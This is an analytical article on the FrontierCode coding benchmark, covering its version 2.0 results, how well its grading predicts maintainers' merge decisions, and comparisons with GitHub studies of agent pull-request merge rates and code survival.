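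| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 40% |

Every model scores lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, but the weaker models drop far more. On version 1.1, Opus 5.5 scores 10.4 points higher than Kimi K3, or about a quarter more. On version 2.0, the gap is 27.8 points, and Opus 5.5 scores more than two and a half times as much as Kimi K3.

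Cognition says the new version separates capability tiers more clearly, and the table supports this. The 14-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 equals almost 19 tasks, too many to attribute to luck. The order within a tier is still uncertain. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points, or fewer than four tasks, and the four models from Grok 4.7 to SWE-2 are within about six tasks of one another.

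Most of the order stays the same on version 2.0. The main exception is SWE-2, which drops from third place to sixth. Cognition launched SWE-2 in September, advertising that it came within a few points of GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the cost. The gap between the two models was 3.3 points on version 1.1 and is 18.9 points on version 2.0.

### Why the weaker models fell further

Extra blockers make any task harder, but their number alone does not explain the wider spread. If an agent met each blocker independently and with the same reliability as before, 43% more blockers would change its pass rate *p* as follows:

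```
new pass rate = p^1.43
```

If we treat the scores as pass rates for simplicity, the formula predicts about 42% for Opus 5.5 and 31% for Kimi K3. Both would lose 12 or 13 points, so the gap between them would hardly change. In fact, Opus 5.5 scored slightly above its prediction and Kimi K3 scored far below. The new tasks and criteria must therefore be especially hard for the weaker models.

Thoroughness criteria are a likely candidate. A model that fixes only the reported bug may pass a small task that requires nothing more, but it fails whenever there is a second copy of the bug. That copy is harder to find in a larger codebase.

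Familiarity with the older version could be another cause. A developer who can run the private evaluation repeatedly may choose training methods that raise their model's score, even without training on the tasks, and part of that gain would disappear on new tasks.

Cognition had the best opportunity to do this, but SWE-2's fall does not look like a sign of it. SWE-2 scores 5.8 points more than Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 6.2 points more on version 2.0, so Cognition's training helped about as much on the new tasks as on the old ones. SWE-2 seems to have fallen mainly because it shares Kimi K3's weaknesses.

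Open-source models look much further behind on version 2.0 than they did on version 1.1. On 1.1, Kimi K3 was within 2.3 points of Opus 4.8's July score, which could suggest that open models were only one generation behind. Cognition writes that open-source models have significant room for improvement, and that Western ones have even more.

### More thinking and more money

More reasoning does not always produce a better patch. In the launch charts, Opus 4.8 did better at low effort than at medium, though perhaps only by chance. An agent that reasons for longer may find a case it would have missed, but it may also make extra changes that a scope check rejects. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where only the tests count, Cursor found that Opus 4.8 with restricted access improved at every step, from 74.4% at low effort to 82.0% at max.

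Higher effort can also make lookups a bigger problem. In Cursor's results, open internet access added 4 to 5 points to Opus 4.8's score at low, medium and high effort, but 8 to 9 points at the two highest settings. FrontierCode publishes each model's best setting, so without an internet rule it could choose a setting partly because the agent had more time to look up the answer.

In its chart of score against cost for version 2.0, Cognition highlights the models on the Pareto frontier, those that no other model beats on both score and price. Opus 5.5 is at the expensive end of the frontier, and Luna, Haiku and Sol are at the cheap end. Cognition singles out GPT-6.1 Sol as especially strong for its cost.

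### Comparing scores from different versions

A score from one version of FrontierCode cannot be compared with a score from another, even for closely related models. The published numbers offer several tempting mistakes:

| Comparison | What it seems to show | What a single version shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with 46.3% (1.0 Main) and Opus 4.8 with 46.5% (1.1 Main) | The models are equally good | Fable 5 leads by 12.0 points on version 1.0 Main |
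| Opus 4.8 with 46.5% (1.1 Main) and Opus 5.5 with 45.5% (2.0) | The newer model is slightly worse | Opus 5.5 leads by 8.1 points on version 1.1 Main |
| Opus 4.8 with 13.4% (1.0 Diamond) and Opus 5.5 with 45.5% (2.0) | Scores more than tripled in under five months | The rise on version 1.1 Main is from 46.5% to 54.6% |

Scores from one version can't be reliably converted into another's. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, the eight models lost from 9.1 to 26.5 points and kept from 40% to 83% of their scores, so neither subtracting a fixed number of points nor multiplying by a fixed fraction would work.

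Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 13 days after the release of version 2.0, so Fable 5.2 is not in Cognition's October table. The table includes GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5.5's 45.5% was the best result when version 2.0 came out, but either of the newer models may since have beaten it.

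## How well the score stands for a maintainer's decision

Lu and colleagues write that any PR that satisfies FrontierCode's criteria "would actually be approved." The definition of a blocker also implies that a maintainer would refuse any patch that fails one. Both are predictions about what maintainers would do, so an experiment could test them.

### The experiment that would settle it

The researchers would show model-written patches for FrontierCode tasks to maintainers of the same projects who had not written the criteria. These maintainers would decide whether to merge each patch without knowing its score or which model wrote it, and the researchers would compare their decisions with the grader's. Two maintainers should judge each patch to show how often maintainers agree with each other, since nobody can expect the grader to agree with them more often than that. That rate may be fairly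 low, because METR's reviewers accepted only about 68% of human-written PRs that the projects had already merged.

Here are invented results for 100 patches:

| | Maintainer would merge | Maintainer would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Patch passes every blocker | 27 | 3 |
| Patch fails a blocker | 13 | 57 |

In this hypothetical case, maintainers would merge 27 of the 30 passing patches, so the claim by Lu and colleagues would nearly hold. But they would also merge 13 of the 70 patches that scored zero, so the true merge rate would be 40%, compared with a pass rate of 30%. The grader and the maintainers would agree on 84 of the 100 patches, which gives a kappa of about 0.65. If two maintainers also had a kappa of 0.65 with each other, the grader would be about as good as a second reviewer. If their kappa were 0.9, the criteria would be missing something that maintainers agree on.

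Lu and colleagues report no experiment in which maintainers judged patches without knowing the grading criteria, and Cognition's post on version 2.0 refers readers to their earlier post for the grading methods. The lead and the researcher who review each task give a second opinion, but they already know the criteria. METR's 2026 study had roughly the right design, though it tested SWE-bench's grading. It needed only four maintainers for 296 patches, so the cost of a similar study should not be prohibitive for Cognition, and the tasks could stay private.

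An easier check would be to count how many of the projects' original, merged PRs fail a blocker. If many did, the criteria would be stricter than the maintainers' actual decisions, although a maintainer might now regret some of those merges.

### One maintainer's taste

The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a short commentary on the launch, objects that a pass rate is a single number, while mergeability combines several properties. A Hacker News commenter made the same point and added that the decision to merge also depends on whether the reviewer wants to take responsibility for the code, which is hard to judge from the patch. Another doubted that anyone could measure the quality of AI-written code when people can't agree on the quality of human-written code. Someone replied that a measure doesn't need universal agreement.

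That reply is reasonable up to a point. One or two people with their own tastes also review a real PR, and a contributor to jsonschema has to satisfy jsonschema's maintainer. Criteria that faithfully record that maintainer's taste measure the right thing for that project. Across dozens of projects, some of the maintainers' quirks should cancel out.

These quirks cancel out only if they are independent. FrontierCode's task writers work in small groups, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task, so a preference within the company could end up in many tasks. A quirk can also hurt one model more than others. Opus 4.8 tends to split multi-line warnings, and it gets no credit on any task where the maintainer has made that a blocker. One easy way to measure the problem would be to have a second maintainer mark the blockers on a sample of tasks, without seeing the first one's choices, and count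 how often the two agree.

### One attempt and no questions

In ordinary review, a maintainer who finds a thirty-line loop in the `initials` fix asks the contributor to use `split()` instead, and the contributor changes it. A FrontierCode agent submits one patch and gets no feedback on it.

A commenter on Hacker News, who otherwise praised the benchmark, argued that the pass rate hides a difference users care about. Suppose two agents each pass 40% of tasks. After one review comment on each failed patch, the first might pass 85% and the second 45%. The first would be far more useful, but both would have the same FrontierCode pass rate. The commenter suggested having a language model play the reviewer, with some of the information in the criteria. The benchmark would then measure how much work the model has to do before the patch is good enough. The commenter also wanted credit for agents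 that flag their own doubts in a short list of questions.

One of the benchmark's outside contributors replied that this would be interesting but harder to measure and automate. The contributor saw more value in agents that work without supervision, which Cognition had been building for two years. The contributor thought that steering an agent mid-task already "mostly Just Works" and that it doesn't scale, because a person can supervise only so many agents at once. Cognition gives a similar reason in its post on version 2.0, saying that users increasingly want models to work autonomously.

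The commenter answered that unsupervised agents still interact with people, only over a longer period. Experienced engineers ask questions before and after they write code, and how well they do this strongly affects whether a project succeeds. When the commenter asked Opus for clarifying questions, it asked many unimportant ones and missed key issues. The commenter expected that as models get better at writing code, working out what people want will make up more of the remaining difficulty. The contributor had "no disagreements".

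Some evidence from 2025 agents goes against the idea that steering mostly works. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) describes a PR to Microsoft's Azure CloudShell in which an agent tried to fix a mismatch between module versions. The agent made several more commits in response to reviewers, but it kept failing the automated tests and never satisfied the reviewers. A maintainer eventually closed the PR.

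Cognition writes on its *Research* page that agents should be "easy to course-correct" and should remain steerable as tasks become more complex, but FrontierCode measures neither quality. Another Hacker News commenter, who plans each change with the model and reviews every edit, found this way of working distinctly worse with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.8 scores 8 points higher on FrontierCode 1.1. That is one person's impression, but a model could plausibly get better at working alone and worse at working with someone.

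The score is based on a single attempt, which is the right test for a team that wants to assign an agent a task in the evening and merge the result in the morning, but it leaves out much of what matters to a programmer who works alongside the agent.

FrontierCode's criteria would suit the test the commenter proposed, because each failed blocker could become a review comment. Cognition could then report a second pass rate after one round of comments. In the `LOG_WARNING` task, this would show whether Opus 4.8 can fix the multi-line warnings once someone points them out.

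### Open-source projects and company code

The open-source projects behind FrontierCode's tasks are used to contributions from strangers. They tend to have written guidelines, a working test suite and a public record of past decisions, so an agent can find much of what it needs in the repository.

Company code is often less tidy. The reason for a strange-looking function may be in a private ticket or in the memory of someone who has left, and the tests may cover only part of the program. An agent has less to infer the conventions from, which could make the work harder than FrontierCode's tasks. But reviewers may be more lenient, since a team with a deadline might accept a clumsy fix that jsonschema's maintainers would send back. It is therefore hard to say whether a company would merge more or fewer of a model's patches than the model's FrontierCode score implies.

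The contributor on Hacker News acknowledged the limits of open-source tasks. Because the code is public, they expected models to master those tasks quickly and score above 80% on the Main set in less than a year. They were more excited about a private version built from reproductions of real customers' problems, perhaps with an edition for an industry such as finance.

### Cognition's commercial interest

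Cognition ranks its own SWE models on a benchmark it designed, but SWE-2 comes sixth of eight on version 2.0, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI lead the table. After the launch, one Hacker News commenter took the older SWE-1.6's very low score as a sign that the benchmark was honest.

Cognition can benefit from FrontierCode without topping it. It chose to measure unsupervised work, the kind of work it sells Devin to do. It also offers competitors' models inside Devin, so a high score for Claude does it little harm. The contributor wrote that model developers and serious customers come to a company such as Cognition essentially for the detailed understanding of a field that it builds through evaluations like this one. These interests give Cognition a reason to present unsupervised, mergeable code as the thing to measure, but they don't mean that any particular score is wrong.

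Outsiders can check the scores only in part. Artificial Analysis runs the version 2.0 tasks itself, which guards against misreported results but does not check the grading criteria. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro went further because OpenAI could read and question the tests. OpenAI had a stake in that audit, since its models compete on the benchmark, but anyone can compare its findings with the public tasks. Auditors could examine FrontierCode in the same way only if Cognition gave them access.

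### Merge rates on GitHub

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents had submitted to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them.

| Agent | PRs | Merged | Merged, documentation | Merged, performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 92% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74% | 46% |
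| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 75% | 67% (only 3 PRs) |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 71% | 35% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 61% | 27% |
| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% | 84% | 55% |

The best model at FrontierCode's launch scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, and the agents on GitHub were older and weaker. The two figures describe different work, so the gap between them doesn't show that FrontierCode is much stricter than real maintainers. The GitHub PRs include thousands of documentation edits and other routine jobs, whereas FrontierCode's maintainers looked for challenging tasks. On GitHub, the person running an agent can discard a bad patch before anybody else sees it, and may also merge the good ones. The agent can also revise its patch after review. FrontierCode counts every attempt, without discards or revisions.

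The overall rate also depends heavily on Codex, which submitted about 65% of the PRs. Without Codex, the merge rate is only 51%.

Even the merge rate for a single agent changes with the choice of PRs. Devin's is 53.8% in this collection and 42.9% among the bug fixes that Alam and colleagues took from the same data. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted only closed PRs in popular Python projects and found that projects merged 512 of Devin's 1,355, or 38%.

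The GitHub data are more useful for seeing which faults maintainers tolerate. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) studied 438 PRs in which agents had reorganized Python code. They ran the lint tool Pylint and the security scanner Bandit on the files before and after each change. Of the 322 PRs that projects merged, 129 introduced new Pylint issues and 27 introduced new Bandit issues. Most of the new Pylint issues were convention violations, such as overlong lines, and the Bandit issues were mainly risky habits rather than severe vulnerabilities.

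Maintainers do merge patches that add lint warnings, so a FrontierCode task that made every new warning a blocker would reject patches like those. But Pylint may flag code that the project's own rules allow. FrontierCode runs the tools the project uses, and a maintainer has more reason to enforce their warnings.

Maintainers seem to care about some of the things FrontierCode grades. Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed automated check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%. Unmerged PRs also tended to change more lines and files, though the differences were modest. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." The size differences and this comment give some support to the scope axis, for which METR's studies had offered little.

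### Why agents' PRs go unmerged

A project can reject a PR for reasons unrelated to the code. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged PRs of all kinds, and Alam and colleagues sampled 326 bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. Both samples come from the same larger collection, and the table groups their categories.

| Main reason | All kinds of PR (600) | Bug fixes (326) |
|---|---|---|
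| Nobody reviewed it, or the review petered out | 228 (38%) | 63 (19%) |
| Another PR did the same work | 142 (24%) | 72 (22%) |
| Tests, build or deployment failed | 99 (17%) | 76 (23%) |
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 34 (6%) | 50 (15%) |
| The project did not want or no longer needed the change | 24 (4%) | 26 (8%) |
| Other, unknown or no longer accessible | 73 (12%) | 39 (12%) |

Faults in the code explain 22% of the cases in the first sample and 39% in the second. These numbers depend partly on judgment. When two people sorted a first round of 50 PRs for Ehsani and colleagues, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.55. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the categories.

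Neither list has a category for code that works but is badly written, and grading for that fault is FrontierCode's clearest difference from older benchmarks. Complaints about such code may be counted under failed lint checks or unfinished reviews. Maintainers may also ask for a tidier version and then merge it, which keeps the PR out of the sample.

In the sample, 27 of Devin's 50 closed bug fixes had gone inactive. Projects closed 54% of Devin's bug fixes without merging them, so inactivity would account for roughly 29% of all its bug fixes. Devin's low merge rate is therefore a weaker measure of the quality of its patches than it seems.

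Projects merged 65.0% of all the agents' bug fixes and closed 26.1% without merging them. If faults in the code explain 39% of the closures, projects rejected only about 10% of all the fixes for that reason. Excluding the PRs that failed for other reasons, projects merged about 87%. That figure is closer to what the benchmark tries to measure, but it isn't equivalent to a FrontierCode pass rate, because people chose the tasks and could ask for revisions. FrontierCode assumes that the project wants the change and that somebody will read the patch, so even an agent with a perfect score would have some PRs fail because they duplicated other work or nobody reviewed them.

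### What happens to the code after the merge

A maintainer who merges a patch is predicting that the code won't cause the project too much trouble later. Some of FrontierCode's criteria depend on similar predictions. For example, the blocker in the `LOG_WARNING` task matters only if somebody later changes where warnings go. Cognition could test such criteria by applying similar ones to merged patches and checking a year later whether the patches that failed them had needed more repairs than those that passed.

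Existing research compares agents' code with people's code as a whole. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed the lines that 1,470 agent PRs and 1,332 human PRs had added to 215 projects. In an earlier analysis of the same lines, they found that later commits changed or deleted 12.0% of Devin's lines within two weeks, compared with 9.6% of human lines and 8.3% of lines from the other agents. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of agents' lines overall and 34.5% of people's.

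For Devin, the comparison depends on how the researchers count. Projects change Devin's lines at 0.90 times the rate of human lines if every line counts equally, but at 1.19 times if every PR counts equally. One enormous PR contains 41.7% of Devin's lines, so it dominates the first figure. Rahman and colleagues tried 22 reasonable ways to compare Devin with people across projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 showed that projects changed Devin's code significantly sooner. Only three did when they allowed for the fact that lines in the same project tend to change together.

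Comparisons within the same project showed no significant difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 projects had both, so the analysis could have missed even a doubling of the rate. Code from the other agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under nearly every method.

Other researchers disagree about agents' code, and their results can depend on how they identify bug fixes. Xia and Miller reported that agents' code needs bug fixes at 1.49 times the human rate. Rahman and colleagues applied the same approach to their own data and found a ratio of 1.37 when they used language models to identify bug-fix commits, but 0.68 when they used keywords. Neither result was statistically significant.

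Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged PRs from agents with 2,275 merged PRs from people. The agents' PRs were about as likely or slightly less likely to introduce bugs, and most of the differences were not significant. This is reassuring about merged code, but maintainers had already filtered out the patches they disliked. FrontierCode measures what agents produce before anyone filters it, so agents can score low even if their merged PRs are no more likely than people's to introduce bugs.

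Code that survives unchanged is not necessarily good. A project may change good code to add a feature, or leave bad code alone because people are afraid to change it. For FrontierCode, the more useful finding may be that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. As long as that is true, maintainers have good reason to demand code that a person can read.
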